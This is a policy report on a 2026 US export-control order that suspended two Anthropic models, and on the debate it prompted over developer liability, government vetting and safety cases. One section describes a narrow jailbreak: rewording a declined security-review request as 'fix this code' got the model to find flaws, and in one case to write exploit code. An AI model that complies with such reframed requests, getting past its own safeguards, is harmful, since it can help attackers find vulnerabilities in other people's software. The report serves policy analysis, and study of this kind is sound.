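# Developer safety responsibility when governments restrict access to an AI model

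## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

The companies that develop the most capable AI models of the day, known as frontier models, have mostly decided for themselves who may use them. A developer trains a general-purpose model, tests what it can do, adds measures against misuse and then sells access over the internet. By the spring of 2026, the best of these models could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, which made them valuable both to people who defend computer systems and to people who attack them.

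In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, to withhold two new models from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later the department allowed one of the models back for a list of approved organisations, and a few days after that it dropped the restrictions. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The models were unavailable for less than three weeks. For part of that time, the government decided who could use a model while Anthropic still decided what the model would do for them. It is not obvious how much of the duty to prevent harm stays with the company under such an arrangement.

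### One model, sold in two forms

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general release with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Organisations that get a model before the general public, or instead of it, are known as trusted partners. Anthropic had started Glasswing in April by giving an earlier Mythos model to twelve US technology and financial firms, because it considered that model's hacking skills too dangerous to sell openly. Fable 5 was a way to sell Mythos's other abilities to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026)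 reported on launch day that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer when users asked Fable 5 about certain topics, including cybersecurity and biology.

Safeguards are the developer's own measures against misuse. The developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests, and outside the model it watches for patterns of abuse and bans accounts. The most important safeguard in this case is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Classifiers let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones, and reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

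A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to do a particular thing it would normally refuse, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful uses. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that people would find narrow jailbreaks and, in time, probably a universal one, since no developer knows how to build safeguards that nobody can get past. A jailbreak's danger depends on its uplift, meaning how much more harm a person can do with the model than with tools already available. If free software does the same job, the uplift is close to zero.

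Two more terms come from outside AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways write them. An argument that Mythos 5 is safe when used by a few dozen vetted security teams would not show that it is safe on a public website. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which in practice usually means that a court can make someone pay the person who was harmed. The hard situation for AI developers is downstream misuse, where a user or other third party causes harm with a model after the developer has made it available. The victim may then seek compensation from the developer because the attacker is out of reach or has no money.

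### From Amazon's researchers to the Commerce Department

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and one of its main suppliers of computing power. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed outside description of the tests. Katie Moussouris, the security firm's founder, wrote it after Anthropic privately asked her to review the researchers' report. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and added new code in which they had planted flaws. They gave the code to Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model and asked for a security review, which Fable 5 declined to do. When they reworded the request as "fix this code", Fable 5 wrote the patches. In several further manual steps, the researchers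 turned the output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

This may have been harmless. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out that an attacker could therefore use the same request to look for flaws in someone else's software. Anthropic later said that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

How the finding reached the government is less clear. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a White House call on another subject, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks might harm the financial system. Jassy apparently also told him that the hacking abilities of every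 lab's frontier models were a worry. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. A Politico source cited in Nolan's *A warning from Amazon* (2026) said the process began when the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done that analysis itself, Kessler said this was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026).

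Officials were probably already inclined to take Amazon's report seriously. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe a dispute over the Glasswing list. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about fifty more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

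Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. Nobody disputes that at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government permission before any foreign national could have access to either model. That included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

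By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all users. It had no reliable way to tell in real time which users were foreign, and the order took effect at once, so it saw no other way to comply. It apologized to customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A suspension is a developer's withdrawal of a model from some or all users because a government has ordered or asked for it. In this one, Americans lost access too, although the order did not concern them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this would happen and used export law because it would take the model away from everyone. That may be right, but it is an inference about the officials' motives.

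Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. About a hundred security professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. On June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a set of approved US organisations but kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This is government-permitted access, meaning that only users approved by a government can use the model.

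Mythos 5 came back online before Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had heavier safeguards, because the government was now judging the users. In the same week, OpenAI held back the full launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and gave it to a small group of vetted partners.

The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier against the Amazon technique and made some promises about working with the government. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on July 1.

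### How export law reached a hosted model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally controls exports by publishing lists of the goods, software and technology that need a licence before they may go to particular places or people. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter to tell a single company, privately and with no public comment period, that certain transactions now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

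Lutnick's letter was of this type but far broader. The licence requirement covered exports of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Straits Times. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

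Lutnick cited two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second is a regulation on foreign military intelligence, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It lets the bureau require a licence where it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in a military-intelligence use in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a further group of restricted countries. The regulation defines such a use quite narrowly, as work on listed military items in support of an armed service's intelligence arm.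 The letter told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but the bureau reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial.

The requirement applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. If a French engineer opens a controlled file in San Francisco, for example, that counts as an export to France. The rule does not cover citizens and lawful permanent residents, but Anthropic had many employees who were neither.

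All of this law developed around things that one party hands to another. Fable 5 is a hosted model: it runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and users send it questions and receive answers, so it is hard to say what crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026) considers the possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, would fit this law best, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But users never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees, including some of the researchers whom Anthropic might need to repair the fault. The model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models as a whole and, as Mayer Brown notes, did not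 identify any controlled item for which they were necessary.

The remaining possibility is that access itself is the export, but the government's own record weighs against this. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told industry that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the bureau's power to such use, which suggests the bureau did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not by itself amount to releasing it.

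The government's best argument is probably distillation. A foreign lab can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access gradually transfers the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make chat access one.

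The order's reach is also a problem, because it turned a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries into a licence requirement for Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' capabilities give the fear of foreign military use a factual basis, but calls a requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 Act attaches to interim controls. Kessler said in July that a letter like the department's needs no interagency review and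 that this one had none.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit might have settled whether the bureau had the power to issue the order, but it ended without a judgment. On the arguments so far, the order looks more likely than not to have exceeded the bureau's powers, but Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

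### A serious flaw, or a routine request

The administration's account came mainly from a June 13 post by David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, which *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarised. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. He also complained that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a bypass as minor. That complaint has some merit, because a company that describes a capability as too dangerous to sell makes any flaw in its safeguards more serious.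 An unnamed source told Axios that there was a "lack of seriousness" about the release, and that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

Anthropic replied that there was little to fix. Its June 12 statement described a "narrow potential jailbreak" that involved asking the model to read some code and repair it, and said the government had so far given only verbal evidence of it. According to the company, the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested the model for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release anything. One person close to the company told Axios that the government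 had known the release date and raised no objection, and another told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

By June 30 Anthropic had reported that three less capable models (its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tested on the single exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the technique gave an attacker almost no uplift, though it is Anthropic's evidence about its own product. Anthropic's first statement had also simplified the facts slightly. It did not mention that Fable 5 had written any exploit code, and it referred only to previously known flaws, whereas Moussouris describes a test set that also included newly planted ones.

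Moussouris read the report as a description of ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model that will repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write a test for it, and "that is not a guardrail bypass". On this reading, the only way to stop the behavior in the report was to make the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic picked Moussouris as the reviewer, and Moussouris also signed the open letter against the controls, which matters when weighing this view. But the credentials are strong. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and spent years renegotiating the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement whose 2013 language on "intrusion software" had accidentally restricted defenders.

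Anthropic's later tests support the technical description. The prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was less accurate, since Anthropic's new classifier blocked the specific technique more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, roughly the trade-off Moussouris had expected. The administration reportedly objected to Moussouris as the reviewer. An unnamed source told Axios, in a remark Kahn repeats, that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

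Anthropic has much the stronger case on the narrow technical point, but that does not fully settle the dispute, because the two sides may have been applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do, in which case a comparison with GPT-5.5 is the right evidence. Or it can restrict a model simply because it has a sensitive capability, which makes the comparison irrelevant. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second test too easily, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

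Officials never made clear which test they were using. Sacks wanted the jailbreak patched, while Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to wait until the government's own security apparatus was "hardened enough", which a developer cannot achieve by improving its safeguards. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but could not say what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic says the White House never raised it in their conversations.

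Hostility between Anthropic and the government makes the motive even harder to determine. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the order. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

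### Three questions from the case

With Lutnick's permission, Anthropic resumed supplying Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards, to a list of organisations that the government had vetted. May a developer in that position rely on the government's approval and do less of its own checking, or does it owe the same care as it would without that approval?

The general public could not use Fable 5 for eighteen days. The model still existed, Anthropic still held its users' data, and people outside the company knew how the bypass worked. The suspension raises the question of what a developer owes, and to whom, while a model that might cause harm is offline but likely to return.

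If someone inside an approved organisation, or a thief with that person's login, used Mythos 5 to break into a hospital's computers, who would be responsible for the damage? The government approved the organisation, Anthropic built the model and decided which safeguards to leave off, and the organisation held the account.

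## The view that the government's permission should decide

On June 26 Lutnick decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic gave them access. One view is that Anthropic then had little responsibility beyond keeping to the list. On this view, officials had weighed the danger with better information than Anthropic had, and a company that stays within a lawful permission has done what it should.

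This view combines two claims. The first is that the government, not the developer, should judge whether a company may release a powerful model, and to whom. The second is that once the government has approved, the developer should not be held responsible for what users do. Someone can easily accept one claim without the other. A state decides who may drive, but a licensed driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian still has to pay for the injury. The main American proposals for vetting models would leave AI developers in roughly the same position as that driver, and the best-developed proposal for relieving developers of responsibility does not involve a government list of users.

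### Who wants vetting, and who wants relief

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, makes the fullest recent case for government vetting. Developers now submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) voluntarily and can stop at any time. Sexton wants the government to require a review before launch and block any model found unsafe to release. The review would continue after release and draw on classified information. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and any decision to block or release a model would have a time limit.

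Sexton leaves open who should do the work. CAISI could easily use classified material, but government agencies are slow, and a White House could use the power for reasons other than safety. The alternative is independent verification organisations, which are private auditors licensed by the government. Politicians would find it harder to pressure them, but the companies they audit would pay their fees.

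The memo does not mention lawsuits or liability. Sexton's closest remark is that clearing a model for release "is not the end of the job", which gives little reason to think that clearance brings relief from liability.

Anthropic also accepts vetting, although it thought the June order unjustified. In a statement that evening, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had already disagreed with OpenAI about relief from liability. Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Anthropic called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

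The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), is the clearest attempt to limit developers' liability on the basis of their dealings with the government. A developer that qualified would not be liable for a "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would normally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a report on the model. But a developer with a broadly similar protocol could instead qualify by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill does not require the agency to finish its tests or the model to do well in them, so a developer could be protected even if the government had formed no view of the model or an unfavorable one.

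The shield is also narrower than the debate about it suggested. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human involvement. An attack on a hospital's computers in which a person directed Mythos 5 would probably fall outside it. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Lawmakers instead passed a different bill, which Governing described as the first state requirement for independent audits of large developers' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

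The leading bill in Congress is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, but it would not protect developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that generally applicable state laws would survive, presumably including the ordinary law of negligence, so a victim of a catastrophe could still sue the developer.

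### Why officials might judge better than the developer

Intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are looking for hacking tools and which companies are fronts, but developers mostly do not. For example, nobody has published the grounds for officials' suspicion of the South Korean firm on the Glasswing list, and the suspicion may have been mistaken, but Anthropic was in a poor position to check it. Because developers lack this information, Sexton wants the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security to take part in the review.

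Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to know what the government's permission is based on. Under an executive order of June 2, developers can voluntarily give the government a preview of the most capable models before anyone else gets access, and the threshold for inclusion is classified. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria. A developer that gets permission may never learn which dangers the officials considered.

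Officials can also investigate an applicant's ownership and criminal record, and prosecute applicants who lie. In June, Anthropic could not even tell in real time which of its users were foreign. Hurel criticizes how Washington has handled access but accepts that vetting experts and controlling their work environment are reasonable grounds for giving some people more access than others.

After the White House asked Anthropic in the spring not to widen access to its earlier Mythos model, Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that bear on national security. Hashim also thought that improvising without any law was a poor way to stop them. Labs' self-interest is another reason to let the government decide. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, wrote in a passage reproduced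 by Willison (2026) that labs depend on the few months after a release, before competition cuts their margins, so every week of delay hurts. Ball was complaining about government delays, but this pressure is also a good reason to doubt that a lab can judge calmly whether its own model needs another month of work.

A common standard would help the more careful companies. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and says that this hurts it with customers. Many users also complained that its safeguards were too broad. A competitor that retains less data and blocks fewer requests can win those customers unless a rule binds everyone. The June order bound only one company. Sexton notes that GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but drew a very different response, and Hurel warns that without a shared standard each lab has to negotiate with the government alone.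 This is a strong argument for a common minimum, but it gives developers no reason to do only what the minimum requires.

The argument from certainty is most relevant to whether a developer may rely on a permission. A company that obeys needs to know how long its permission will last and what would end it, and Anthropic knew neither. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the June decisions as "recurring flip-flopping".

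Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to state the basis for an emergency order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. No official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. A later secretary could perhaps avoid this rule by citing foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and continuing to use export law.

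Even if all this worked, the developer would know only whether it could sell the model, not whether a victim could sue.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) tried to supply that missing certainty through protection from tort claims, in which people seek money for wrongful injury or loss.

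Under the scheme, a legislature sets up a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the AI industry. Each body publishes safety and security standards. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which certifies that the developer meets the standards and audits the developer every year. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. A developer that doesn't join remains under the ordinary law.

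A developer that behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence loses the protection. The certifier can also withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards. If the certifier is negligent, for example by ignoring violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and then every developer it has certified loses protection, even those that did nothing wrong. Ball intends this to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier, since one client's disaster would expose the others to lawsuits. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. There are only a few frontier developers, so a commission might well hesitate to remove protection from several of them at once, and the threat would then be a much weaker deterrent.

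The safe harbour would cover only customers' misuse. A developer could still be sued if a model escaped from the developer's testing environment and defrauded people, and it would still have to obey consumer-protection and civil-rights statutes. Ball also suggests milder versions, in which the protection stops at a ceiling such as $500 million in property damage, or a court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

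Ball argues for relief from liability because judges and juries with no particular expertise would otherwise write the first standards for AI, in whatever order accidents happened. Ball also expects that victims would sue the richest company in the chain, regardless of who was most to blame. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent that ran partly on an Anthropic model. If a firm had caused harm with Manus, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest company to sue, though nobody sues the telephone company over a fraud committed by phone. Ball adds that liability usually depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and that with general intelligence it is hard to say which harms would not be foreseeable.

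This argument is persuasive for general-purpose models and ordinary crimes, but much less so for Mythos 5. Telephone companies do not limit service to vetted customers to prevent fraud, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of the risk of hacking, so a hacking attack using it would be foreseeable.

Ball's scheme would not have protected Anthropic in June. It would certify how a developer runs its safety work, with an annual audit, whereas Lutnick's list determined who could have access. Ball dislikes such lists. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the June executive order a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and in the passage Willison reproduced he wrote that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". Ball has since joined OpenAI, as River Page reported in The Free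 Press. OpenAI backed the Illinois shield, but Ball's paper proposing the scheme came out more than a year before he joined the company.

Legislators have taken up parts of the idea. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the nonprofit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, turned it into model legislation. A California bill with a full shield from tort liability failed. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five certifiers, whose approval would help a company in court but not shield it entirely.

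LawAI mainly objects that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the FRONTIER Act, expects competition to reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers may not want a strict verifier either. Another dispute is how far protection from lawsuits would weaken a developer's own safety efforts.

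### When the permission is narrow or wrong

A government can approve an organisation without considering what happens if someone steals its passwords. It can test a model's hacking ability and miss other risks. It can also change its mind, as it did over Fable 5 three days after a launch it had reportedly not objected to. Officials could say that Amazon's finding was new evidence, but a developer that had treated their earlier silence as final approval would have had little reason to keep looking for jailbreaks.

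Supporters of this view can reply that a bad permission calls for better vetting, and that a second judge would bring back the problems vetting was supposed to solve. Developers would again judge their own products without the government's intelligence, and each would set its own bar. A private company could also shut out a bank or hospital that officials had decided needed the tool. Sexton proposes improving vetting through reviews that continue after release, time limits on decisions, and a budget of at least $100 million a year for CAISI, whose present $15 million Sexton considers too little for systematic assessment. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

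The reply works well against a developer that wants to be laxer than the government, but less well against one that wants to be stricter, because permission to supply a model is not normally an order to supply it without safeguards. Anthropic could block an approved user whose requests looked like the start of an attack without overruling anyone's judgment that the organisation was trustworthy in general. Better vetting would not easily catch that attack, since the requests arrive on Anthropic's servers, perhaps months after officials approved the user. Sexton calls a finding that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants oversight to continue after it.

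## The view that the developer keeps the whole duty

The opposing view is that a government's approval is only a minimum requirement. Officials decide whether a company may go ahead, but the company still owes all the care it would have owed without their involvement. On this view, Anthropic had the same duties when it supplied Mythos 5 to Lutnick's list as if it had picked every customer itself. Governments have long licensed dangerous work, and the rules for nuclear power and offshore oil leave the main responsibility for safety with the company that holds the licence.

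### Nuclear plants and oil platforms

A nuclear operator needs a regulator's approval before it can start up a plant, but it remains responsible for the plant's safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards that many countries use in their own regulations. The first principle in its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) gives the prime responsibility for safety to whoever is responsible for the plant. A company with a licence keeps this responsibility, which "cannot be delegated", for the plant's whole lifetime. A footnote adds that a company without a licence is not excused either, so the duty comes from running the plant rather than from the licence.

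The IAEA treats radiation limits in a similar way. Regulators set a maximum dose, but operators must also keep doses as low as they reasonably can. A plant that keeps its workers just under the limit when cheap shielding would have halved their exposure has obeyed the limit but failed in this further duty.

Britain adopted a similar rule for oil platforms after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large North Sea platform run by Occidental, on July 6, 1988. The accident killed 167 people, according to an evaluation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain.

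The government told the House of Commons that the Department of Energy had inspected Piper Alpha regularly, found deficiencies and successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of them (Hansard, 1990). But Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought the inspection system focused too little on how the company managed safety. Senior managers were too easily satisfied that all was well, and the company had not properly prepared people on the platform for a major emergency.

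The first of the Cullen inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to write a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator. The operator would keep the primary responsibility, with the regulator continuing to review the case. Ministers turned this into regulations that took effect in May 1993. Energy Secretary John Wakeham told the Commons that offshore safety had always been the operators' responsibility and that Cullen had made clear that a regulator could not be expected to assume it directly (Hansard, 1991).

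Regulators also changed how they wrote the rules. Barrell (1992), who worked on the new regime, described a programme to replace the existing offshore legislation with "goal-setting regulations", which state the result an operator must achieve but let it choose the method. This matters for responsibility because a company that followed a detailed rulebook can say after an accident that it did what the government told it to do. A British advisory committee had warned in 1979 that heavily interventionist licensing tended to shift responsibility away from operators.

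An operator still needs the regulator's acceptance. According to the HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, it commits an offence if it runs an installation without an accepted safety case. The regulations also require operators to have independent experts check their equipment, but the experts have no duties under the regulations, and the operator must make sure the checking works. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the European Union passed an offshore safety law under which a regulator's acceptance of an operator's report does not transfer any responsibility for controlling major hazards to the regulator.

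There are good practical reasons to leave the duty with the operator. Its staff are on the platform every day and know which valve sticks and which supervisor skips the checks, while an inspector visits only occasionally. The operator can also stop work within minutes, which an onshore inspector cannot do. Finally, the operator earns the profits, and it could save money on safety if somebody else had to answer for accidents.

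Much of this is true of Anthropic and Mythos 5. Anthropic trained the model, receives the requests on its servers, and can block an account immediately, whereas the Commerce Department can only revise a list. When Fable 5's safeguards needed repair in June, Anthropic trained the new classifier.

The comparison is imperfect because Piper Alpha was an accident on a platform that Occidental's own managers ran, while misuse of Mythos 5 would be a deliberate act by somebody outside Anthropic. One could argue that the approved organisation is the real operator and that Anthropic is more like a manufacturer. The IAEA gives designers and manufacturers responsibilities, but not the prime one. The comparison with an operator works best for a hosted model, since the developer takes part in every use. It would be much weaker if Anthropic gave the customer the model's weights to run on its own computers.

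### OpenAI's blueprint and a stricter alternative

OpenAI took a position close to this one on June 2, ten days before Lutnick's order. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test each model together with its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision and publish the findings and its response to them. OpenAI also wanted the law to preserve accountability for severe harms, without "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". A safe harbour shields a company from liability if it meets set conditions.

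Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could never point to the government's permission, because the government would not give any. But nuclear and offshore operators keep the duty for safety even though their regulators can refuse permission. OpenAI's plan also leaves the duty with the developer, but it does not let the government refuse permission.

Khan (2026) calls this the weakest point in the design for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit after a biological attack does not undo the attack. Khan's critique, from the Institute for Security and Technology, has the same title as OpenAI's document, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It also objects to the deadline. If CAISI did not finish its evaluation on time, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the evaluation would offer the least protection when the agency was busiest.

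Khan also complains that "no blanket safe harbors" is "a stance rather than a standard". OpenAI did not define severe harm or say how careful a developer has to be, who could sue, or whether following the federal rules would shield a developer or only count as evidence of care.

In April OpenAI had backed the Illinois liability shield, which was conditional. A company could support a shield of that kind and still oppose a "blanket" safe harbour, so it is hard to tell how far OpenAI's position had changed.

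OpenAI also wants federal law to pre-empt, or displace, state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. Americans mostly bring injury claims under state law, so a court that read the pre-emption broadly might remove some of the accountability that OpenAI says it wants to keep. Khan warns that Congress could displace state rules years before the federal tests meant to replace them are ready.

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published a stricter plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Under the plan, a federal regulator would set minimum safety standards for the few developers that train the largest models and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its own published safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers might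 later take over some of the work of checking that developers follow their frameworks, but they would never judge whether the frameworks were good enough.

ARI explicitly says that no examination result, from the government or a private verifier, would give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption that it was not liable. This is nearly the reverse of Ball's proposal, in which certification protects developers from lawsuits. ARI would give verifiers some protection while the government was also examining the same risks, but would reduce it once the public depended mainly on the verifiers' work.

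The standards would be a floor in other ways too. The regulator could not let the public's margin of safety fall from one review to the next, and states could pass tougher laws. If a developer showed that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator might then require it of everyone. That partly answers the worry that careful companies lose customers to careless ones, since a competitor that blocks fewer requests might keep its advantage only until the next review. Until then, the careful company would still be at a disadvantage.

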